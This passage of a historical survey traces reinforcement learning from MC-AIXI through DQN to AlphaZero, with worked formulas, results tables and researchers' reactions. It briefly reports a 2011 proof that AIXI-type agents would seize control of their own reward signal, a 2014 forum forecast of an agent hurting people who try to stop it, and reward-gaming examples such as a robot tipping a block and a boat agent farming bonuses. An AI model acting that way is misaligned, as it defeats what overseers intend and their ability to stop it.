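where T is the number of earlier simulations that reached this point, Tₐ is the number that then took action a, and C sets how much to favour neglected actions. The average reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose C = 1 and, out of 100 simulations, 90 took action A and averaged 0.6, while 10 took action B and averaged 0.5. A scores 0.83 and B scores 1.18, so the next simulation tries B, which may have been unlucky. Once a simulation goes beyond the part of the tree already built, it makes random moves up to the planning limit. The search then adds the total reward to the averages along the path.

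AIXI would explore exactly when the expected reward from the new information outweighed the reward lost by exploring. MC-AIXI planned too few moves ahead to account for most of that benefit, so the team also made it choose random actions, less and less often as it learned.

### Eight small problems

The eight small problems included mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and a simplified poker with three cards. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it. Running on an ordinary workstation, MC-AIXI came close to optimal play on all eight. It did at least as well as two earlier learning programs on every problem where the team could test them.

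Tiger is a good example of what the agent had to learn. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the wrong door, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer only 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two answers that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and the average reward for opening is about 6.7. The agent therefore has to combine several observations before acting, without being told what listening does.

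Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with one-step planning, which tries each action in turn, continues every simulation with random moves, and picks the action with the highest average reward. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Tree search | One-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
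| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Simplified poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

One-step planning did about as well on most of the problems. The big exception was Extended Tiger, where the agent can listen only while sitting and open a door only after standing up. Random moves rarely complete that sequence, and a score of −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by only listening. Veness and colleagues concluded that their problems mostly tested whether the agent could learn an accurate model. The experiments were therefore better evidence for the context trees than for the planner.

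The agent learned slowly. It needed half a million steps to master noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and five million for a card game with three cards.

### Pac-Man

Pac-Man was the largest test, with a 17 by 17 maze, four ghosts and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received only a 16-bit observation, which covered the walls next to it, any ghosts or food in a direct line of sight, whether food was nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gained 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze.

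The agent played better with more experience and with more simulations per move. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, perhaps because it used so little history. The best possible score is unknown, so it is hard to say how good the agent was.

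The agent also started with some help from the team, which chose the memory depth, planning limit and exploration rate separately for most of the problems. The Pac-Man observations already encoded what mattered in the game. Learning to recognise a ghost on a screen would have been much harder.

### What more computation could do

Steady improvement on Pac-Man made Veness and colleagues "optimistic about the ability" of the agent to scale with extra computing power. They had a parallel version of the search running on four to eight processor cores and suggested several ways to enlarge the set of patterns the agent could learn. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter version of the work, Veness, Ng, Hutter and Silver wrote that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved".

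The team was more careful in the longer paper, warning that the agent would do badly in any environment that a context tree of limited depth cannot predict, and that a large tree would need a prohibitive amount of experience. They called it "unrealistic" to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio.

A raw Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, so a 96-bit context would cover fewer than 14 pixels. A deeper tree could cover more, but it keeps separate counts for contexts that differ in a single bit, and most of those contexts would never occur twice. Faster computers would allow more simulations per move but wouldn't solve this problem. The experiments supported optimism about search but much less about prediction, which the team's own results suggested was more important.

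### Early reactions

Hutter was the most enthusiastic. In 2012 he called MC-AIXI (in full, MC-AIXI-CTW) a "practical breakthrough" that finally muted the criticism that his work was only a theory. He wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and that this "seems feasible for (a variant of) MC-AIXI-CTW".

Hutter was right that one program could learn many arcade games, as DQN soon did with dozens of Atari games. But DQN used a neural network and did no planning. Hutter's claim about his own method went further than the evidence, given the limit on images that he and his co-authors had already stated. The claim is also difficult to test, because he used the word "variant" without saying how much of the design could change.

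MC-AIXI seems to have had modest uptake outside this circle. Hutter observed that machine learning researchers were largely uninterested in general intelligence, and he or Veness co-wrote much of the later research that builds on MC-AIXI. They too had become more cautious by 2014, when *Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare and colleagues) listed MC-AIXI among several methods that had done impressively on small problems but had proved hard to scale. The main difficulty was that errors compound when a program plans with a learned model. If each simulated step is right 95% of the time, a run of twenty steps is right only 36% of the time.

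AI safety writers used MC-AIXI as evidence that AIXI was more than an abstraction, though they acknowledged that some experts saw approximating it as a poor route to human-level AI. They were mainly interested in AIXI's exact definition, which let them prove things about agents that nobody could yet build. These proofs did not depend on how well MC-AIXI played Pac-Man. One of them, by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011, showed that some agents of this type would seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing the task meant to earn it.

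### The 2014 argument on LessWrong

In 2014 several people on the forum LessWrong argued about whether MC-AIXI was a step towards dangerous AI. One of them, who had written a version of the program, said that context trees are bad at connecting events separated by a lot of noise, and that the search struggles when there are many possible actions. The commenter saw these as only technical problems. If an academic found a better sequence predictor, the same agent on an ordinary laptop might go from winning at Pac-Man to winning at *Robot Wars*, a television contest between fighting machines. The commenter thought that at about that level it might start to threaten human safety, because it could physically hurt people who tried to stop it.

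Others objected that a better predictor would not be enough to win an open-ended contest, and that a champion fighting robot would hardly endanger humanity. One person replied that the name AIXI was no reason to panic and that TD-Gammon would be a better one, but added that TD-Gammon was already 22 years old, so it did not fit a story about an imminent explosion of machine intelligence.

The more serious disagreement was about how much work remained. MC-AIXI's defenders said that it reduced general intelligence to predicting sequences, a well-defined problem on which researchers can measure progress. A critic replied that the reduction doesn't help if one part of the problem is as hard as the whole. The critic added that, since the field began, people had been presenting crude programs that supposedly only needed scaling up, and the scaling up had never happened.

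The *Robot Wars* forecast was an overreaction. An agent that planned four moves ahead from 16-bit observations gave little reason for such a forecast, and no version of MC-AIXI is known to have come close to fulfilling it. The defenders had a better point about prediction, since the general-purpose agents of the 2020s are built around models trained to predict text. The critic described the past fairly but was wrong to assume the future would resemble it.

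The remark about TD-Gammon was probably more apt than intended, because DeepMind had already published its first Atari results in 2013, using a neural network and reinforcement learning as TD-Gammon had. The remark's premise was that a program with no great successor after 22 years was harmless.

### What came of it

Several researchers who developed MC-AIXI later worked at DeepMind. Silver and Veness co-authored the 2015 DQN paper, and Veness also helped create the Arcade Learning Environment, the collection of Atari games that researchers used to test DQN.

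*Compress and Control* kept the idea of learning by compression but dropped the simulation of future events. For each action and each possible total of future reward, the program trains a separate model of the screens where that action led to that total. When a new screen appears, the program estimates the reward from the models that predict the screen best. The method learned to play some Atari games effectively, on problems far larger than simulation-based methods had handled.

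The context trees found another use in exploration. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, had improved the predictor so that it covered more patterns at a similar cost. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used a simplified version to measure how familiar an Atari screen was. An agent cannot simply count its visits, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Instead, they compared the probability ρ that the model gives a screen with the probability ρ′ that it would give after seeing the screen once more, and calculated a "pseudo-count":

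N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability would rise from 0.010 to 0.011, N is about 10, as if the agent had seen the screen ten times. If it would double from 0.001 to 0.002, N is about 1. The agent received a bonus reward of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.016 for one with an N of 10.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, most earlier agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, a version of DQN learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Bellemare and colleagues called their context-tree model "rather impoverished" compared with the best image models of the time, but it learned very fast. It also had a much smaller role than in MC-AIXI, because a neural network chose the actions. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), tried replacing the context trees with a neural network too.

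In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, returned to Solomonoff's idea of a universal predictor. They trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs. With unlimited capacity and data, such a network would in theory learn to predict as Solomonoff's method does. Larger networks did better in their experiments, and large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. On data from randomly generated context trees, the largest networks matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data.

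On sequences longer than those in training, however, the transformers were often the worst of all the networks tested. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), which argues that ordinary transformers already approximate Solomonoff's method to some degree, suggests that the cause may be how these particular networks encoded position. Their training included no positions beyond the 256th symbol. The experiments also covered only the predictive half of AIXI, with no planner to choose actions.

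## DQN (2013–2015): one program learns dozens of Atari games

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. The London company DeepMind described a first version that played seven games in 2013, and a stronger one that played 49 in the journal *Nature* in 2015. MC-AIXI's designers had thought it unrealistic to expect their program to handle real images. DQN did so with a neural network, and its design started from TD-Gammon.

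The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play Atari 2600 games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the reasons the environment's creators gave for choosing them: the games are varied, each is interesting enough to resemble a problem someone might face in practice, and other people made them, so AI researchers could not design the test to suit their own programs.

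### Learning the value of each action

TD-Gammon chose its moves by scoring the positions they led to, so it needed to know the rules. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game doesn't know what the buttons do. Q-learning estimates the value of each action directly, so it doesn't need to know this in advance. Q(s, a) is the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. An agent with good estimates can pick the action with the highest value.

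The correct values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward that follows the action, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount, which DQN set to 0.99. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. An agent can improve poor estimates by repeatedly moving the left side of the equation towards the right.

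A table of values would be useless for Atari, so DQN used a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and output a value for each available action. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from Pong, a simple form of table tennis. When the ball was far away, every action had a value of about 0.7. As the ball came closer, the value of "up" stayed high but the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would miss the ball and lose a point.

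DQN received a reward of +1 whenever the score rose and −1 whenever it fell. This let the same settings work in games that award single points and games that award thousands, but large and small gains earned the same reward. The agent began by pressing buttons at random. The share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames and stayed there for the rest of training.

### Keeping the training stable

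DQN used two techniques to prevent the divergence that had put many researchers off neural networks.

The older one is experience replay. The agent stored the situation, action, reward and next situation for each of its last million steps, and trained on random batches of 32 steps instead of the most recent ones. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order teaches the network little and can push its weights in one direction for a long time. The agent's behaviour also affects what it sees. If it starts to favour moving left, most of its new experience will be from the left of the screen, and it may never learn that moving left was a mistake. Random batches from a large memory also include experience from before the change.

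DeepMind added the other technique, the target network, after the 2013 paper. It uses a copy of the main network to calculate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The copy stays fixed for a set number of updates, and then the program replaces it with a new one. Without a fixed copy, an update that raises an estimate can also raise that estimate's target.

For each stored step, training reduces the squared error

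(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

where θ stands for the weights of the main network and θ⁻ for those of the copy. Suppose the agent moved left in Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, and earned a reward of 1. The main network had valued that move at 3.2. The copy values the three actions available next at 2.4, 3.0 and 1.9, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97 and the error is 0.77. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight whose gradient is 0.5 changes by 0.1 × 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.04. That change alone raises the estimate from 3.2 to about 3.22. If the game had ended on that step, the target would have been just 1 and the error −2.2, which DQN would have cut to −1 to avoid a violent correction.

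The earlier example of divergence shows how the two techniques differ. It has no rewards, and a single weight w values position A at w and B at 2w. Suppose the agent trains only on the move from A to B. If w is 1 in the target network, the target for A is fixed at 1.8, so w rises to 1.8 and stops. When w is next copied to the target network, the target becomes 3.24, so the target network slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. Now suppose the replay memory contains nine steps that stay in B for every move from A to B. The value of w that best fits all ten steps is about 0.92, then 0.85 after the next copy, and it keeps shrinking towards the correct answer of 0.

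Neither technique guarantees stability in general. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in the 2013 paper that they had no proof of convergence, but none of their experiments diverged. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's announcement of the *Nature* paper, reported that performance deteriorated severely without replay. Botvinick and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, considered reliable training, more than the scores, the real breakthrough.

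### From seven games to 49

The table gives average scores from the 2013 paper. The "best earlier" column covers programs that learned linear formulas from hand-made features.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
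| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the linear programs on all seven games and the human on three. DeepMind claimed the best result on only six, because a method that evolved its networks had done better at Space Invaders with the help of a hand-made object detector. Space Invaders was also the only game that required a change of settings. DQN normally received every fourth frame, but that made the lasers invisible, so for this game it received every third.

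The 2015 version had a larger network and trained for five times as long. It beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed the bricks there.

DeepMind chose DQN's settings by testing them on five games, then used the same settings for all 49. However, it trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and using about 38 days of playing time, so no single network could play them all.

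DQN made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring an underground maze. A player may need to take hundreds of correct actions before the first reward, so an agent that starts with random actions may never receive a reward to learn from. Mnih and colleagues cited the game as an example of the long-term planning that no existing agent could yet do.

### What "human-level" meant

The human scores in the *Nature* paper came from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The tester had no sound, because DQN had none, and could not pause or reload a game.

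DeepMind put every game on a common scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%:

100 × (DQN − random)/(human − random)

On the 2013 scores, this gives DQN 560% for Breakout and 10% for Q*bert. The average of the two is 285%, which looks far better than human even though DQN played Q*bert far worse than a human.

The *Nature* paper counted 75% or more as human-level, and DQN reached that on 29 of the 49 games. It beat the tester on 47% of them, according to a note in the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Two hours was also little practice for a professional, and the best human players would have set a higher standard on many games. "Human-level" was therefore a generous description, but the paper defined the term precisely.

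### Reactions in 2014 and 2015

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for a reported $400 million. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, suggests that results like these inspired the purchase. When the deal was made, the public had seen only the paper on seven games. The price shows Google expected a lot from the company, but Google was also paying for the staff and their unpublished work, so we can't tell how much of it was a reaction to DQN.

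DeepMind's Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first general-purpose agent to learn a wide range of tasks directly from raw pixels. They hoped that the technology would one day let people ask Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and that similar algorithms would help scientists make discoveries in medicine and physics, but they gave no dates for either.

The press went further, with the *Guardian* reporting in a headline that people had hailed the agent as a "first step towards true AI". Ben Goertzel, who had long worked on artificial general intelligence, quoted the headline in *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI* and disagreed. He thought DQN was "good solid work" but not a breakthrough. He pointed out that researchers can tune a system to simple video games as a class without tuning it to any particular game. He would be more impressed by a program that could move to a new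 domain, and he thought deep reinforcement learning was only a moderate part of what human-level AI would need.

Walsh, an AI researcher at the Australian institute NICTA, was more impressed and called the paper groundbreaking. But he recalled that TD-Gammon's success had not carried over to chess or Go. He thought deep learning was good at things people do without much thought, such as recognising a cat, and doubted it would be as good at proving difficult theorems or scheduling an airline's planes. He expected a backlash within a few years, when the technology failed to justify the money companies were spending on it.

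Some people were more worried than excited. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, had warned of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. An article in Player.One, *Google DeepMind Atari Demo Is Impressive But AI Doesn't Scare DARPA Roboticist*, contrasted his warning with an interview with Gill Pratt of DARPA, the American military's research agency. Pratt said such concerns were legitimate for some point in the future, but there was a "tremendous gap" between them and current abilities. He said a robot could, for instance, tell a soda bottle from a pair of glasses without knowing what either was for. Pratt was talking about AI in general, and the article applied his remarks to DQN.

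### How much practice it needed

The most influential technical criticism compared how people and DQN learn. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues (2016) calculated that DQN had played each game for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human tester had practised. They focused on Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Despite the extra practice, DQN's Frostbite score was less than 10% of the human score.

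Improved versions eventually did much better but still learned slowly. After two hours, one was barely better than random play. It reached 19% of the tester's score after 116 hours, 46% after 231 hours, and 83% after the full training. Two of the paper's authors tried the game themselves. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and, within 20 minutes of practice, scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the tester's average of 4,335.

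That was an informal test with two people. A reviewer also objected that the comparison was unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since a machine that learns like a person would need to use what it already knows. They added that a person can immediately take on a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, but DQN would have to train again.

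### Small changes to a game

Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colours or objects in a game would ruin DQN's performance. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) tested a similar idea on A3C, a later DeepMind method that learned faster than DQN. They trained A3C on ordinary Breakout, then changed the game without retraining it. The table compares A3C with their own program, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan.

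| Version of Breakout | A3C | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear at random | 6.83 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −0.11 |

A person would hardly notice the higher paddle. However, the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kansky and colleagues did not report how well A3C played the ordinary game. They trained it on only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of DQN's training, so it may never have played well. Their own program also received a list of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to find them in the image. Giving A3C similar information raised its score with the higher paddle to 11.10, still far below their program's.

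A more recent test supports their conclusion. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports how trained agents scored when all the cars were stopped, which should make crossing easier. Two agents that had scored 33 in the normal game scored 0, and another fell from 31 to 7. They had evidently learned to respond to moving traffic rather than learning the general idea of crossing a road.

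### "Doesn't work yet"

By 2018 some of the strongest criticism came from people who used the method every day. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, wrote that whenever people asked him if reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't and expected to be right at least 70% of the time. Irpan worked on robotics at Google and admired DQN, which he called "absolutely nuts at the time".

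Irpan complained about how much practice the agents needed. Rainbow, the best descendant of DQN at the time, needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games matched the human one. The 2015 version of DQN had not reached that level even after 200 million frames. Irpan also pointed out that an ordinary tree search with access to the game's simulator could easily outplay DQN. The comparison is unfair to DQN, which did no search, but it matters to anyone who has a simulator and just wants a good player.

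Training was unreliable too. Irpan ran the same program ten times on the simple task of balancing a pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started with. Three of the runs failed. He wrote that this failure rate, which would suggest a bug in most software, counted as working in deep reinforcement learning.

Atari games also have a ready-made reward, the score, but most real tasks do not. Irpan describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack one block on another. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race because the bonuses earned more points.

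When he looked for practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, the best he could find were two Google projects, one to save electricity in data centres and one to design neural networks. The methods Boston Dynamics had published for its walking robots were older control techniques, though many people thought the robots used deep reinforcement learning.

Irpan nevertheless expected the method to work eventually and described several ways it might. Researchers could first train a network by a faster method and use reinforcement learning only to fine-tune it, or they could learn the reward from human ratings. He ended by inviting people to ask him again in a few years.

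### Atari after DQN

Two years later, Chen Tessler of the Technion, a university in Israel, replied to Irpan in a post titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, which argued that researchers had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list. He had a good case on Atari. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard collection, including Montezuma's Revenge.

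Agent57 is a descendant of DQN that still learns action values and replays stored experience. It also receives a bonus for unfamiliar screens, much like the pseudo-count bonus described earlier. Its network learns 32 policies, which range from highly exploratory to purely score-maximizing, and a separate controller learns which to use in each game.

The policies also have different discounts, which was crucial in Skiing, where the player receives the reward only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate. With DQN's discount of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004 of its full size, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. With 0.9999, the highest discount Agent57 used, the penalty counts for about 0.90 of its full size. But such a high discount makes the estimates very noisy, and the agent needs more practice.

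Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) introduced an agent called MEME, which needed at most 390 million frames, or about 75 days, to pass the baseline on any game. The median improvement across games was smaller, with MEME needing 35 times fewer frames than Agent57.

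Other researchers instead asked how well an agent can play after a fixed amount of practice. The Atari 100k test allows 400,000 frames, a little less than the two hours that DeepMind's tester had. Kapturowski and colleagues consider the test useful but warn that it encourages researchers to focus on games where rewards are easy to find. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, two hours may not be enough for any program that starts with no prior knowledge.

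### Which expectations held up

People who expected the method to master Atari were right. DQN did well on many games, and its designers openly reported the ones it could not play, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Five years later, a program built on the same principles beat the human baseline on all the games, so treating Montezuma's Revenge as a permanent limit would have been an underreaction.

The method also spread to much harder games, and Botvinick and colleagues list Dota and StarCraft II, along with a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. Goertzel was therefore too dismissive, at least about the method, when he said that DQN was not a breakthrough. DQN had beaten nearly every earlier approach on dozens of games and shown that neural networks could learn reliably from rewards, which many researchers had stopped expecting.

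DQN's method was harder to put to practical use. A program can play Skiing for 41 years in a simulator, but a robot can't practice by trial and error for that long, and office work has no score that changes every few seconds. An undated Technion post, *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, argued that success in games did not bring researchers much closer to systems that work in the real world. This was too pessimistic about reinforcement learning in general but largely right about DQN's approach, in which a network starts from random weights and learns only from a score.

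Kumaran and Hassabis's trip planner is a good example. AI assistants can now plan a trip through Europe, but they are language models that first learned from text and were then trained with reinforcement learning, often with rewards based on human ratings. Irpan had listed both steps among the futures he thought possible. He doubted reinforcement learning in the short term but was confident in it in the long term, and that was probably the best judgement of the method anyone made in these years, although nobody has counted how often he was right when he said it wouldn't work.

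Expectations about general AI are the hardest to judge. The claim "first step towards true AI" included no date or test, so it could never be proved false. Musk gave a deadline but never explained what would count as seriously dangerous. Goertzel's view had better support, because DQN had to learn each new game from scratch and gave no sign that it could move between domains. The gap Pratt described was also real in 2015, though he did not say how long it would take to close.

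Walsh was right to doubt that playing Atari showed an ability to reason. His broader doubts about deep learning look weaker now that deep networks prove difficult theorems.

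## AlphaZero (2017): mastering Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone

The program AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing millions of games against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games or advice on strategy, and reported in December 2017 that it had beaten a champion program in each game. Like TD-Gammon, it used a neural network to judge positions, and like MC-AIXI, it chose moves with Monte Carlo tree search.

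DeepMind developed AlphaZero from AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some people took these programs as a sign that simple, general methods could overtake human experts very quickly, while others thought they revealed little beyond board games.

### How it learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. TD-Gammon's network only scored positions. AlphaZero's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

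Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 ways the game might continue. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP/(1 + N)

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that tried this move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. The number c sets how much weight P gets and grows slowly during the search. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates v there, and the program includes that estimate in the averages for the moves along the path. MC-AIXI would instead have continued the simulation with random moves.

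Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. So far, 79 simulations have tried A and averaged 0.1, while 19 have tried B and averaged 0.3. If c is 10, A scores 0.1 + 8/80 = 0.2 and B scores 0.3 + 2/20 = 0.4, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it might receive 600 of the 800 simulations.

The program turns these counts into new probabilities, here 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and uses them to choose its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position in the game, training then reduces

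(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p stands for the network's probabilities, π for the ones from the search, and the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) If the network estimated v at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is 0.8², or 0.64. The second part is 1.26 in the example above, and would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network learned to propose 0.25 and 0.75 by itself.

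A better network guides the search to better moves, and the network improves further by learning from those moves, without a human having to say which ones were good.

AlphaZero's search also suits a neural network, whose estimates always contain errors, because it averages those estimates. Strong chess programs had used a form of minimax for at least forty years, and minimax passes the largest errors up to the final decision. If four positions are all worth 0 but the network rates them 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, picking the highest rating gives 0.3, while averaging gives 0. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging allowed a network that evaluates positions slowly but well to compete with much faster programs.

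### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The original AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate the winner. DeepMind trained the first network to imitate human experts, then improved it through self-play. The search judged a position by combining the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, a simpler program than AlphaGo, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It had a single network, took only the stones on the board as input, played no quick simulated games and learned entirely from self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised TPU chips, while its opponent used 48.

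The next table compares the versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The AlphaGo Zero listed is a larger version that trained for 40 days.

| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | AlphaGo Zero's method, plus human games and features | 4,858 |
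| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The last row shows that the program still relied heavily on search, which added more than 2,000 points.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Tesauro had found a similar result with backgammon in 1992.

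AlphaZero removed most of the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples, which would not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It had also treated every game as a win or a loss, so AlphaZero had to allow for draws. The settings were the same for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves. Like DQN, AlphaZero still trained a separate network for each game.

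The first results came from matches of 100 games.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 34 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to update the network. One TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many games.

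Chess programs had already learned through self-play with some success. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, which learned a linear formula through self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Giraffe, from 2015, reached a similar level with a neural network. Both relied on hand-made features and conventional chess search. Plaat considers AlphaZero the first game program to be both general and strong.

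### The argument over the chess match

Leading grandmasters were playing in London when the chess result came out, and Doggers collected their reactions in *AlphaZero Chess*. Sergey Karjakin said he would pay perhaps $100,000 for access to the program. Fabiano Caruana was amazed by the program but doubted that it would change his results much. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that Stockfish would evaluate its position as fine for about 20 moves while the position was getting worse. Kit Woolsey had admired TD-Gammon for a similar strength in judging positions.

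Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said the score of its match against AlphaZero meant little. Each program had exactly one minute per move, which kept Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions as its designers had intended. The Stockfish version was also a year old and had too little memory for the number of processor threads it was running. Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. He called the "4 hours" of learning highly misleading because of the hardware behind it.

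Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was mistaken, since AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs only in training. It played the match on one machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish had 64 threads.

DeepMind dealt with most of the complaints a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Stockfish now ran on the same type of hardware as in the computer chess world championship, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Out of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. It still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

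Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%, and its Elo lead from about 100 points to about 50. Several conditions had changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The first match had probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but the program was clearly stronger than Stockfish. The remaining objection was that TPUs and ordinary processors are hard to compare.

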